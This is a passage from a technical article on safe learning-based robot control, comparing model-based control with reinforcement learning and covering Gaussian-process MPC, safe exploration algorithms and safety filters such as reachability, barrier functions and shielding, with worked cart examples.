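Fifty-one samples is far fewer than the millions of steps common in reinforcement learning, but more than a fitted model would need here. Without noise, a designer who knows that the car has two states can predict its next position from the last two positions and the last two inputs. Six suitably varied samples are enough to determine the four coefficients of that prediction. The designer can then use the fitted model for a plan of any length, whereas DeePC needs a longer recording for a longer horizon. Schoellig and colleagues mention newer versions of DeePC that reduce this requirement. DeePC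 avoids the modelling step but still assumes linear dynamics.

#### Bumpy ground

Measurement noise makes recordings inconsistent with one another. A window of 24 steps contains 24 inputs and 24 positions. On flat ground without noise, the inputs and the starting state determine the positions, so only 26 of these 48 numbers can vary independently. Noise removes that restriction. A recording of 71 samples contains 48 windows, and noisy windows can in general be combined into any sequence, including one in which the car reaches its target while the motor does nothing. A planner that only minimizes its cost function would choose such a fictitious plan.

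To prevent this, DeePC allows small mismatches between the plan and the measurements, since noisy measurements may not fit any combination of the recorded data exactly. It also penalises these mismatches and large weights on the recorded data, but the designer has to choose how strong the penalties are.

Schoellig and colleagues tested this version with measurement noise on bumpy ground, where the car is no longer linear. The controller needed more data to stabilize the car, and some error remained. With well-chosen penalties, its performance came close to that of MPC with a flat-ground model, which is itself wrong on this terrain. Extra data did not help on flat ground, where the assumptions were exactly true. On bumpy ground it helped average out the noise but could not remove the nonlinearity.

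### A race between the two traditions

In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), Song, Romero and colleagues found that reinforcement learning outperformed optimal-control methods at flying a drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. Optimal control, the branch of control theory that includes MPC, relied on more structure here, using a planner to compute a path and a separate controller to make the drone follow it. Song and colleagues trained a neural-network policy on the task itself, in a simulator with domain randomization. Training took minutes on a standard workstation, and on the real drone the policy reached 108 km/h and accelerations of more than 12 times gravity.

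Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it had a better objective, not because it optimized its objective better. For example, suppose a gust pushes the drone wide of its path just after a gate. Flying straight to the next gate may be fastest, but a controller that minimizes distance from the planned path will steer back towards the path, even if this loses time. The path is useful prior knowledge when the model is accurate, but following it limits how the drone can respond to effects that the model leaves out.

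The learned policy also came from a model of the drone, the simulator, so the experiment didn't compare using prior knowledge with using none. It also measured racing performance rather than safety guarantees, so it isn't evidence against using optimal control to keep a robot within hard limits.

By contrast, structure helps in a 2026 example by Schoellig and colleagues. They take a feedback controller that balances a pole on a cart, fix all of its gains but one, and tune the last by Bayesian optimization, which fits a probabilistic model of how the cost depends on the gain and uses the model to choose the next value to try. This found a nearly optimal value after five 30-second runs, or two and a half minutes of data. The designer had already supplied most of the solution by fixing the other gains.

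### What makes a comparison fair?

Comparisons across papers can exaggerate how much data prior knowledge saves. Brunke and colleagues give figures of about 80 seconds of data for MPC with a Gaussian process model and about 9 hours for PPO, a ratio of roughly 400 to 1. The figures come from different tasks, so the ratio mixes the effect of prior knowledge with the difference in task difficulty and is weak evidence about either method.

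Even on the same task, sample counts don't measure all the effort a method requires. An hour of data is much easier to collect in simulation than on hardware, and the 80 seconds exclude the time an engineer spent writing the nominal model. A fair comparison would report that time along with the amount of data.

Yuan, Hall and colleagues built safe-control-gym, an open-source set of simulated tasks with a cart-pole and simple drones, so that control and reinforcement learning methods could run on the same problems. Control methods can use the equations of motion and the constraints in symbolic form, while reinforcement learning methods can interact with the simulator without using the equations. Researchers can give every method the same disturbances or the same errors in the robot's mass. Schoellig and colleagues recommend that benchmarks compare how much data and prior knowledge each method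 needs, as well as its computing time, robustness, safety, and performance in new conditions.

### When does a prior cost more than it saves?

Tu and Recht describe a common rule of thumb among reinforcement learning practitioners: model-free methods need more data but perform better in the end, because errors in a model don't limit them. A simple calculation shows when the advantage changes sides. Suppose a designer can fit either a simple model with p coefficients or a flexible one with q. With noise of variance σ² and N measurements, least squares gives an average squared prediction error, due to noise alone, of about σ²p/N for the simple model and σ²q/N for the flexible one. If the simple model has the wrong form, it also has a squared error b² that no amount of data removes. The flexible model becomes better when

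N > σ² (q − p) / b²

If the wrong model has 2 coefficients and the flexible one has 20, with σ = 1 and b = 0.3, the wrong model gives better predictions for the first 200 measurements. A wrong prior is therefore often useful while data are scarce, but designers who keep it too long get worse predictions than the flexible model would give.

The formula describes average error over conditions like those in the data, but safety often depends on conditions outside them. Suppose the cart approaching the wall weighs 1 kg and its brake delivers 4 newtons at low speed, but only 3 newtons above 3 metres per second. The designer assumes a constant 4 newtons and tests the brake at 2 metres per second. Every test gives a mass of 1 kg, and the error bar on the mass shrinks. The model then predicts that the cart can stop within 2 metres from a speed of 4 metres per second. It actually needs about 2.3 metres,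 so if it starts braking 2 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 1.5 metres per second. More tests at low speed would make the designer more confident in the predicted distance without correcting it.

Schoellig and colleagues show the same effect with a car that learns the height of the ground from noisy measurements, with a gap where it has no data. If the designer chooses wave-shaped functions that match the true terrain, the model predicts the ground correctly across the gap, so the car doesn't need to collect data there. With the wrong functions, the prediction can be wrong and the error bars too narrow to show that the car needs more data.

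In the drone race, the problem was a restriction on what the controller could do, not a false assumption about the physics. More data can't help when the best behaviour isn't among the controller's options, so the designer has to change the objective or the form of the policy. Broad domain randomization also reduces performance, and Schoellig and colleagues note that it is hard to predict by how much.

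A designer can test a doubtful assumption by relying on a weaker one. If the cart starts braking 10 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, even a 2 kg cart stops in time as long as the brake delivers at least 1.6 newtons. From a few such runs, the designer would learn that the brake is weaker at high speed, without first trusting the 4-newton figure.

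## How can a learned model be used without trusting it too far?

A designer who has a rough model of the robot can keep it and learn only the model's error, called the residual and written f̂ in the problem statement. If the learning method also provides error bars, the controller can rely on the learned correction where they are narrow and keep a larger safety margin where they are wide. This works as long as the error bars are about right, which is easier to achieve for a single parameter, such as a cart's mass, than for a neural network.

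### The cart after one push

Suppose someone pushes the cart with a force of 1 newton, far from the wall, and the sensors measure an acceleration of 1.0 m/s² with an error of at most 0.1 m/s². Like the earlier braking record, this measurement gives a range for the mass, from 1/1.1 to 1/0.9 kg, or 0.91 to 1.11 kg. The original lower limit narrows this to 1 to 1.11 kg. At 2 metres per second, the heaviest cart in this range needs about 0.56 metres to stop, so the policy can start braking 0.56 metres from the wall instead of 1 metre.

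A push of 2 newtons with a reading of 2.0 would lower the upper limit to 1.05 kg, because the same sensor error is a smaller share of the measurement. But pushing the cart to learn its mass takes time away from the task. Schoellig and colleagues describe controllers that weigh information against task performance by adding an information term to the objective, an approach called dual control. The 1-newton push doesn't help with a 2 kg cart, since a reading of 0.5 is compatible with any mass up to 2.5 kg. The controller still brakes at 1 metre, which is the distance that cart needs.

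Robust adaptive MPC builds this reasoning into tube MPC. It starts with a cautious set of parameters, removes those that contradict the data, and shrinks the tube to match. Brunke and colleagues place it at safety level III, but the guarantee depends on the bound on the noise. Suppose the cart's mass is 1.2 kg and the sensor read 1.0 because it was off by 0.17, more than the bound allows. The designer would then rule out the true mass, and the cart would hit the wall because it needs 0.6 metres to stop.

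### Error bars on an unknown function

The mass is a single number in an equation whose form the designer knows, but the error in a model is often a whole function, for example when a brake's force changes with speed in an unknown way. A Gaussian process (GP) gives a prediction and an error bar for such a function at every point z, where z is a state and an input together. The designer chooses a kernel κ(z, z′), which specifies how strongly the function's values at two points z and z′ are related.

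For each recorded step, the designer subtracts the nominal prediction from the measured next state and collects the differences in a list y. At a new point z, the GP's mean and variance are

μ(z) = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(z) = κ(z, z) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of recorded points, k is the list of kernel values between z and each recorded point, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. The complete prediction is the nominal model plus μ(z). The variance starts at κ(z, z), its value before any data, and falls by the amount the data explain. Since y doesn't appear in the second formula, the error bar for a fixed kernel depends on where the robot collected data but not on what it measured there, so even a very surprising measurement doesn't widen the bar.

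Suppose the cart's brake should deliver 4 newtons at every speed v. The designer expects errors of about 0.5 newtons and chooses the kernel 0.25 exp(−(v − v′)²/2). A single test at 2 metres per second gives 3.7 newtons, with noise of 0.1. The formulas then give these forces in newtons:

| Speed (m/s) | Predicted force | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
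| 2 | 3.71 | 0.10 | 3.52 |
| 2.2 | 3.72 | 0.14 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 3.83 | 0.40 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 0.50 | 2.97 |

Far from the data, the prediction returns to the nominal 4 newtons and the error bar to its original width. A cautious designer would calculate braking distances from the last column. The kernel determines how quickly the error bar widens, so a badly chosen kernel can make the bar far too narrow at 4 metres per second.

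A controller can use these bars without any planning. Brunke and colleagues describe a method for quadrotors (drones with four rotors) that multiplies the learned correction by a factor between 0 and 1. When confidence in the GP is low, the factor is near 0 and the drone flies mostly on its nominal controller. Computing time is a practical obstacle because it grows with the cube of the number of records, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Schoellig and colleagues mention methods that keep only some of the records or relearn only when the current model is no longer accurate enough.

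### Planning with a Gaussian process

MPC can use the error bars to decide how much room to leave. At each time step, GP-based MPC works as follows:

1. Starting from the measured state, the planner predicts the mean state along a candidate plan: x̄(i+1) = f̄(x̄(i), u(i)) + μ(x̄(i), u(i)).
2. It propagates the uncertainty. A common approximation is Σ(i+1) = A Σ(i) Aᵀ + S, where Σ is the covariance of the predicted state and starts at zero. A describes how the next state changes with the current one, and S is the GP's variance at that point.
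3. It tightens each constraint by β standard deviations of the predicted state.
4. It finds the best plan under the tightened constraints and applies the first input, as in ordinary MPC.

In the simplest tube MPC, the designer fixes the safety margin in advance, making it large enough for the worst model error in any state. When the margin instead depends on where the plan goes, the planner can keep it small by choosing a route through states where the learned model is reliable.

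Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this with the simulated car described earlier, which learned the height of the ground from data with a gap. The car now has to use a GP model of the ground to reach a target without exceeding a speed of 0.6. The bumps are 0.01 high, but the slope reaches 0.18, enough for gravity to accelerate the car at about 1.7 m/s². With β = 2, the planned mean speed plus two standard deviations must stay at or below 0.6. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the planned mean can be at most 0.5. If the error is Gaussian, a car with a planned mean of 0.5 has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 0.6 at that step.

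Without a margin, the car exceeded the speed limit. Setting β to 2 reduced the violations but raised the cost. When Schoellig and colleagues added measurements from the missing stretch, the car had a lower cost and no violations with the same β.

Uncertainty also grows along the plan. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the total error after ten steps has a standard deviation of about 0.063. As in tube MPC, feedback limits this growth. A rule that halves the existing error at every step keeps the standard deviation below 0.024. The car in the example also uses a feedback rule.

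### What the approximations cost

The figure of 0.063 holds only if the errors are independent, but a model that overestimates the brake at one step will probably overestimate it at the next. Ten identical errors of 0.02 add up to 0.2, about three times the predicted standard deviation. Some planners ignore this correlation to keep the calculation manageable.

A Gaussian distribution doesn't stay Gaussian when it passes through a nonlinear model, so planners also approximate the result, for example by treating the model as linear around the plan. Many hold the GP's variances fixed over the planning horizon to run in real time. Brunke and colleagues warn that such approximations can cause the method to violate the probabilistic constraints it is supposed to satisfy.

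Two standard deviations may also be too few. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a result in which the true function stays within β standard deviations of the mean at every point and after every update, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(n/δ)))

B bounds the size of the residual as measured by the kernel, and n is the number of state variables. The information gain, γ, is the most that could have been learned about the function from the data so far. For B = 1, γ = 10, n = 2 and δ = 5%, β is about 6.4. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the planned speed would have to drop from 0.5 to 0.28. Using β = 2 allows a higher speed but gives up this guarantee.

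Some planners replace probabilities with sets and propagate an ellipsoid that contains every plausible state. This can restore a worst-case guarantee, but Schoellig and colleagues write that the confidence regions it requires are often hard to obtain or too conservative. The terminal set that keeps the planning problem solvable is also difficult to construct for a Gaussian process model, so designers often use a backup controller or a soft constraint instead.

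Another option is to leave the learned model out of the safety calculation. In one method that Brunke and colleagues review, tube MPC enforces the constraints with a linear nominal model and a known error bound, while the planner uses the learned model only to predict how well a plan will perform. If the learned model is bad, the robot performs worse but still satisfies its constraints. The drawback is that the safety margins don't shrink as the robot learns.

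### A drone with the wrong weight

Brunke and colleagues tested GP-based MPC on a simulated quadrotor that had to stabilize itself without crossing a diagonal boundary. The nominal model was linear and assumed a mass and moment of inertia 150% of the true values. They fitted the GP's settings offline using 800 randomly selected state and input records, the 80 seconds of data mentioned earlier.

An ordinary linear MPC with the same nominal model quickly broke the position limit. It predicted a slow climb at full thrust, but the real drone was lighter and accelerated more. The GP-based planner corrected for the model's error, stabilized the drone, and kept a distance from the boundary proportional to its 95% confidence interval.

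This experiment shows that a residual model can correct a large error in the nominal model, but the test was quite easy. The error came from two wrong constants, which a designer could have estimated directly, probably with much less data. A GP is more useful when nobody can write down the form of the error, as with aerodynamic effects near the ground. Brunke and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration, not as evidence that one method is better than another.

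### Training a policy inside a learned model

Model-based reinforcement learning uses a learned model as a simulator. The robot collects data, the program fits a model and trains a policy on simulated runs, and the robot runs the new policy to collect more data. With a trained policy, the robot doesn't have to solve a planning problem at every step. The model can also be a neural network, which handles large datasets and many state variables better than a GP.

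A single network's prediction doesn't show how much data supports it. Designers therefore train an ensemble of several networks, each trained on a different random resampling of the same records. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance estimates the noise, and disagreement between the means indicates a lack of data. For a cart that has often braked fully from 2 metres per second, the networks might all predict a speed between 1.59 and 1.61 metres per second after a tenth of a second. From 4 metres per second, a speed at which it has never braked, their predictions might range from 3.3 to 3.8.

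Training a policy makes the model's errors more dangerous, because the program searches for whatever earns a high reward in the model. If the model wrongly predicts that the brake is much stronger above 5 metres per second, the policy will learn to approach the wall at those speeds. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) call this model exploitation in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. The search does not favour errors that make the simulated robot perform worse, so model errors tend to make the policy look better than it is.

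Safe exploration methods treat uncertainty differently for reward and for safety. They consider a set of models that fit the data. For reward, the program can be optimistic and favour actions that would pay off under a plausible model, which gives the robot a reason to find out whether that model is right. For safety, it is pessimistic and requires

J_c(π, f) ≤ B for every model f in the set

where J_c is the expected safety cost and B the budget. For the cart after the push, optimism means trying to get the performance of a 1 kg cart, and pessimism means leaving room for one of 1.11 kg.

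#### Growing a safe region

In 2017 Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause introduced a method that starts from a safe policy and gradually expands the region where the robot can operate. As Brunke and colleagues summarize it, the designer supplies a Lyapunov function, an initial safe policy, and limits on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to the next. A GP learns the unknown part of the dynamics. The program uses the GP's error bars to cautiously estimate the region from which the robot will return to its target under each policy, then chooses the policy with the largest region. The robot explores the most uncertain states inside this region, and the new data narrow the error bars, which allows the region to grow.

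The brake example shows why small steps help. After one test at 2 metres per second, the standard deviation is 0.14 newtons at 2.2 metres per second but 0.50 at 4. A test at 2.2 is therefore much less risky, and its result reduces the standard deviation at slightly higher speeds.

The method guarantees stability with a stated probability, but it is hard to apply to complicated robots because the practical version divides the state space into a grid, which quickly becomes too large as the number of state variables increases. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add that the method relied on someone resetting the system at every time step.

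### Testing every policy on sampled models

Finding the worst model in the set exactly is usually impossible. Vignola and colleagues replace the search with a finite number M of sampled models. Before the first run, their program draws M random functions from the GP, each a complete candidate for the robot's dynamics. Before every later run, it adjusts the samples to keep them within the latest error bars.

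The program then selects the policy with the highest reward under the GP's mean, subject to two conditions. The policy must keep the safety cost below a slightly tightened budget in all M models. It must also visit enough uncertain states, measured by the sum of the standard deviations along its path. Other methods encourage exploration with a reward bonus, whose size the designer has to tune. Here, the exploration condition has no effect when the policy with the highest reward is already informative. Once no safe policy satisfies the exploration condition, the program drops it and returns the best safe policy.

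For the cart, the samples could be masses between 1 and 2 kg. Before the push, the policy would have to work for masses up to almost 2 kg. After the push, the program would lower every sample above 1.11 kg to 1.11 kg.

#### What the proof requires

The safety proof assumes Gaussian noise, a residual that fits the chosen kernel with a known bound on its size, and at least one policy that is safe with some margin under every initial model. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected safety cost stays within its limit in every episode. With further conditions on the kernel, learning also ends after a finite number of episodes. The bound on that number scales as γ³/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward, so halving ε at least quadruples the bound.

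The final policy is nearly optimal only among the policies that the robot can reach by changing its initial policy gradually while keeping it safe. If a car's initial policy steers it to the left of an obstacle, it might never find a faster route on the right, because the policies in between would make it hit the obstacle.

The proof also needs at least one sample to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. The required number of samples is roughly

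M = ln(1/δ) × exp(n(B²/2 + φ))

where φ increases as the required closeness becomes stricter, and B is again the bound on the residual. If B²/2 + φ is 5 and δ is 5%, a robot with two state variables needs about 66,000 samples, and each further variable multiplies this by 148. The tightening of the budget is equally demanding. For runs of 100 steps with a safety cost of at most 1 per step, two state variables and noise of 0.1, a tightening of 1 requires a sample within about 0.000007 of the true dynamics. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on M is conservative and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. But an experiment with fewer samples is evidence that the method works, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

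#### From simulation to a race car

Vignola and colleagues first tested the GP version on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with five training runs each. The policies stayed within the safety limit in every episode and reached nearly optimal rewards. A version that enforced the limit only under the GP's mean broke it on both tasks, which suggests that checking the sampled models prevented the violations.

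They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The controller ran 60 times a second, and both the motors and the position measurements were delayed. To help the policy cope with the delays, they gave it the last five measurements, 45 numbers in total. The program started from a dataset of real drives and used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a GP.

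Over three training runs, the car earned more reward than its initial policy and stayed within the safety limit. The safety cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a limit above zero would permit a light bump against a tyre. A version that averaged the ensemble's cost estimates, without requiring each one to meet the limit, had higher safety costs during training. The safety theorem covers GPs but not the ensemble used on the car.

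### Falling back on a safe policy

Wendl and colleagues developed a different algorithm, SOOPER, that starts from a cautious policy. The designer can train this policy in a simulator or on existing data. It must be safe but needn't be good at the task.

While the robot is running, the program adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. The estimate assumes the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. A penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty makes the estimate pessimistic without a search for the worst model. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, suppose the cart's budget is 0.1 expected crashes and it hasn't used any of it. The program lets the cart keep coasting if the pessimistic estimate is 0.05, but switches to the cautious policy and brakes if it is 0.12.

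The new policy trains on simulated runs in the learned model. Each run ends where the cautious policy would take over, and its final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. Training therefore favors avoiding a takeover whenever the new policy can safely do better. Extra reward for visiting uncertain states encourages the robot to collect data that will make later estimates less pessimistic.

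The proof relies on similar assumptions about the noise and the kernel. It also requires known limits on how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and error bars that contain the true dynamics. The cautious policy must be safe in every initially plausible model, and its expected safety cost from every state must be no higher than the best permitted policy's. This last condition may be hard to check for states the robot has never visited.

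Under these assumptions, every episode stays within the budget with probability at least 1 − δ. Wendl and colleagues also bound the regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best safe policy. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from a factor for information gain. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee covers the reward of the final policy but not the reward lost during learning.

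#### Results on five tasks and a car

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies under one set of dynamics and continued training under another. SOOPER stayed within the safety limits on all five tasks, and its rewards were at least as high as those of the other methods that stayed within the limits. It also worked on a cart-pole task where the policy received three small greyscale images instead of the state.

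The hardware test used a race car, controlled 60 times a second, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's equations of motion. Over five training runs, the final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious one, and the car satisfied its safety constraint throughout.

These results are encouraging for learning on a real machine, where most constrained reinforcement learning methods give no protection during training. However, the two papers share four authors and use similar cars, so their evidence is not fully independent. Their methods also limit only an expected sum of costs, a safety level I constraint, and assume that someone resets the robot between episodes.

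### Can neural error bars be trusted?

The proofs rely on GPs or on error bars that contain the truth, while the cars used neural ensembles. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that disagreement between the networks in an ensemble helps show where a learned model is wrong. When they compared a model with the true dynamics in one example, the prediction errors were small near the training data and large elsewhere, and the disagreement followed a similar pattern. They therefore stop a simulated run when the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

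Small errors in a learned model can build up over a long run. Without discounting, one bound on how much a model can overstate a policy's reward grows roughly with the square of the run's length. When the model consists of several networks, a common way to simulate a run is to pick one at random at each step. On a one-dimensional random walk, this exaggerated the system's randomness because it mixed uncertainty about the model with the system's own noise. Frauenknecht and colleagues use Infoprop, which combines the networks' predictions into one estimate, keeps a running total of the information lost to model error, and ends the run when that total becomes too large.

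The method has worked on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without constant control. With 11 minutes of data from the real machine, a policy trained this way raced substantially better than a nonlinear MPC controller. The simulated training that saved this data took a lot of computation and ran on a high-performance cluster.

A policy can perform well even if the model's error bars are the wrong size. Suppose a model's actual errors are 0.1 in one region and 1.0 in another, while its predicted standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.1. The model correctly ranks the second region as less reliable, so a threshold on disagreement could keep the policy out of it. But a safety margin of two standard deviations would be too small in both regions. Frauenknecht and colleagues present stronger evidence that the ranking is right than that the error bars are the right size. Their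 paper is also a position paper about methods they largely developed themselves, and they assume that the networks are flexible enough to represent the true dynamics.

Networks with the same inputs and training data can also make the same mistake. If every recorded stop used a cold brake and temperature isn't an input, all the networks will predict about the same stopping distance, and it will be too short for a hot brake. Wendl and colleagues found their ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in practice, and they mention methods for correcting the size of error bars after training. However, Schoellig and colleagues consider reliable uncertainty estimates for neural networks an unsolved problem.

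A designer can check the error bars by counting how many new measurements fall within them. If the errors are Gaussian, bars of two standard deviations should cover about 95%. Small probabilities take much more data to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand measurements fall outside a given bar, a designer needs about 3,000 independent measurements without a miss. The measurements also have to come from the states the new policy visits, because bars that are accurate for the old policy's data may be too narrow elsewhere.

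## Can a safety filter make any learned policy safe?

The hybrid methods described so far build caution into the planner or the training program. A safety filter instead handles safety separately from the task. At each time step, a learned policy, which may contain no information about the constraints, proposes an input, and the filter checks it before it reaches the motors. The filter passes a safe input on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe input. The policy can learn with little prior knowledge because the designer puts nearly all of that knowledge into the filter.

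At each step the filter solves a small optimization problem:

minimize |u − u_learn|²

subject to f(x, u, w) ∈ Ω for every w in the uncertainty set

Here u_learn is the proposed input and Ω is an invariant set that lies within the constraints. The input u must also respect the motor limits. Because Ω is invariant under any disturbance, the problem has a solution at every step.

Because this argument doesn't depend on the policy, a filter can protect a robot whose policy is untrained or even random, as long as the robot starts in Ω and the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics. Safety critics in reinforcement learning also reject dangerous inputs, but they use a learned prediction of failure instead of a model with error bounds.

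### The cart and a 4-newton push

Suppose the cart in front of the wall has a motor as well as a brake. A positive u now means a push towards the wall and a negative u means braking, each up to 4 newtons. The cart is 1.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second. Its policy has learned only to go fast, and it proposes a push of 4 newtons for the next tenth of a second.

The designer knows that the mass is between 1 and 2 kg, so Ω contains the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/4, the stopping distance of a 2 kg cart. The push would bring a 1 kg cart to 2.4 metres per second, 1.28 metres from the wall. At that speed a 2 kg cart needs 1.44 metres to stop, so the new state is outside Ω and the filter rejects the push. The filter would allow coasting, which would leave the cart 1.3 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, a speed from which a 2 kg cart can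 stop in 1 metre. But the filter makes the smallest change that keeps the cart in Ω, so it reduces the push from 4 newtons to about 2.68.

If an earlier test push has shown that the mass is at most 1.11 kg, the cart needs only 0.80 metres to stop from 2.4 metres per second, and the filter allows the full 4-newton push. Data about the dynamics can therefore make a filter less restrictive without changing the policy.

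With the wider range, the filter is stricter than it has to be. Only a 1 kg cart would reach 2.4 metres per second, and it could stop in 0.72 metres. A 2 kg cart would reach 2.2 metres per second, 1.29 metres from the wall, and could stop in 1.21 metres. No cart with a constant mass in the range would hit the wall after the push. The filter still rejects the push because Ω contains only distances and speeds. After the push, the calculation again allows every mass from 1 to 2 kg, although the correct mass could be worked out from the new speed.

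The cart's safe set comes from a formula for the stopping distance. Most robots have no such formula, and the main types of filter differ in how they obtain the safe set.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis computes the safe set by working backwards from failure. It gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest margin to the constraint that the robot will have at any future time under the best control inputs and the worst disturbances. A state is safe if V(x) is at least zero. For the cart, the margin is the distance to the wall.

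The computation starts with V₀(x) = margin(x) and repeats

V_{n+1}(x) = min( margin(x), max over u of min over w of Vₙ(f(x, u, w)) )

until the values stop changing. Each repetition looks one more step ahead. At 2 metres per second, the first one shows that a 2 kg cart less than 0.19 metres from the wall will hit it within a tenth of a second even under full braking. The second extends the unsafe region to 0.36 metres and the third to 0.51. After the tenth it reaches 1 metre, the full stopping distance, and further repetitions don't change it. The name Hamilton-Jacobi comes from the differential equation that takes the place of this recursion in continuous time.

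The result is close to the largest safe set for the assumed dynamics and disturbances. The calculation also gives the safest input in each state, so a simple filter can let the policy act inside the set and apply the safest input near the edge. While the robot is running, the filter only has to look up stored values.

The difficulty is how much computation must be done beforehand. With 100 grid values for each state variable, the cart, which has two state variables, has 10,000 grid points. A pole on a cart, with four, has 100 million, and a drone, with twelve, has 10²⁴. Schoellig and colleagues explain that this exponential growth has led researchers to develop approximate and learned versions.

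### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b(x) describes a safe set by a formula instead of a grid. It is at least zero inside the set and negative outside, and the filter requires

b(next state) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. At the edge of the set, b is zero, so it may not fall at all. Further inside, it may fall by a limited amount at each step. The condition is similar to the one for a Lyapunov function, but it keeps the robot in a set without pulling it towards a target.

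For the cart, b = d − v²/4 works. It equals 0.5 at 1.5 metres and 2 metres per second. After a push of u newtons on a 1 kg cart, it equals

0.3 − 0.105u − 0.0025u²

If α(r) = r, this only has to be at least zero, which gives the limit of 2.68 newtons again. If α(r) = 0.5r, b may lose at most half its value in one step, and the largest permitted push is 0.47 newtons. If α(r) = 0.2r, the filter doesn't allow coasting and brakes with about 1.95 newtons. A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently, while α(r) = r delays intervention until the last moment.

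Schoellig and colleagues point out that checking the condition takes little computation because it involves only the next step. In continuous time, for robots whose equations are linear in the input, the filter is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. In discrete time the problem can be nonconvex, although the cart's problem is convex.

Finding a valid barrier function b is harder than using one. The distance d doesn't qualify, even though the constraint is d ≥ 0, because d can still be positive when a crash is already unavoidable.

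A function can also be valid but too restrictive. For speeds up to 2 metres per second, b = d − v describes a set that braking can keep the cart in. But at 2 metres per second, this set requires a distance of 2 metres, so a cart at 1.5 metres is outside it and the filter can't guarantee the cart's safety. Reachability doesn't have this problem, and its value function can serve as a barrier function. For the cart, V is exactly d − v²/4.

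### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a description of a large safe set in advance. At every step it looks for a plan that starts with an input as close as possible to the one the learned policy proposes, satisfies the constraints throughout, and ends in a small terminal set where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. This is the MPC problem from control theory with an objective that measures how far the first input is from the proposed one, instead of task performance. The remaining inputs show that the robot can reach the terminal set without violating the constraints.

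The argument for recursive feasibility carries over from MPC, and with bounded model errors the planner tightens the constraints, as in tube MPC.

For the cart, the terminal set can be the states in which it has stopped in front of the wall. The policy's freedom then depends on the horizon. At 2 metres per second, a 2 kg cart needs ten steps of full braking to stop. With a ten-step horizon, the filter replaces the 4-newton push with full braking, because no other plan stops the cart within the horizon. With eleven steps it allows coasting, and with twelve a push of up to 2 newtons. From thirteen steps onwards, only the wall limits the push, and the filter allows up to 2.68 newtons, the same as with the largest safe set. A planner with a nine-step horizon would find no plan, although the cart is in no danger.

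Schoellig and colleagues describe this as shifting computation from finding a set in advance to optimizing while the robot runs. For linear dynamics and constraints, the online problem is a quadratic program. For nonlinear robots it is nonconvex, so it is slower to solve and a solver can fail to find a plan that exists.

#### Shielding

Shielding uses a simulation instead of searching for a plan. In the predictive version, the designer chooses a backup policy in advance, such as full braking. Before the robot applies a proposed input, a program simulates one step with that input, followed by the backup policy. The robot applies the input if it stays within its constraints in the simulation, and otherwise switches to the backup policy. For the cart, a shield that uses the same set Ω would respond to the 4-newton push with 4 newtons of braking, whereas a filter would only reduce the push to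 2.68 newtons.

Simulation also makes it easy to check each mass separately. A shield can simulate the push followed by full braking, once for a 1 kg cart and once for a 2 kg cart. Both stop in time, so the shield can allow all 4 newtons. It then has to use what the push reveals about the mass. If the sensors measure 2.4 metres per second afterwards, the cart must weigh 1 kg, and a check that still included 2 kg would find no safe plan.

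### What each filter costs

The table follows the comparison by Schoellig and colleagues, with a row for shielding. "Bound" means a bound on the disturbances and the model's error.

| Filter | Known in advance | Work before operation | Work at each step | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Model and bound | A value for every grid point, exponential in the number of states | Look up values | Close to the largest safe set for that bound |
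| Barrier function | Model, bound and a valid function b | Finding b, which is hard for nonlinear robots | A one-step problem | Usually a smaller set than the largest; a small α adds caution |
| Predictive filter | Model, bound and a small terminal set with its own controller | Little | A planning problem over the whole horizon | Less with a longer horizon, more with a larger bound |
| Shield | Model, bound and a backup policy | Little | One or more simulations | Rejects any input that this backup policy can't recover from |

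All of these have versions for bounded disturbances (safety level III) and for random ones (level II), but they all need a model. A designer who has only a simulator, or only data, can't write down f or a bound on its error, which is when learned policies are most attractive. Two methods published in 2026 try to build the filter from learned dynamics. The designer still has to specify which states count as failures, although some filters learn this from images.

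### A predictive filter on neural networks

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, present UPSi, a predictive filter that plans with an ensemble of neural networks. Earlier filters of this kind were open to model exploitation, since their plans could rely on the model's errors. UPSi adds a constraint that keeps the plan where the model is reliable. For each state and input, it computes the ratio

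noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions)

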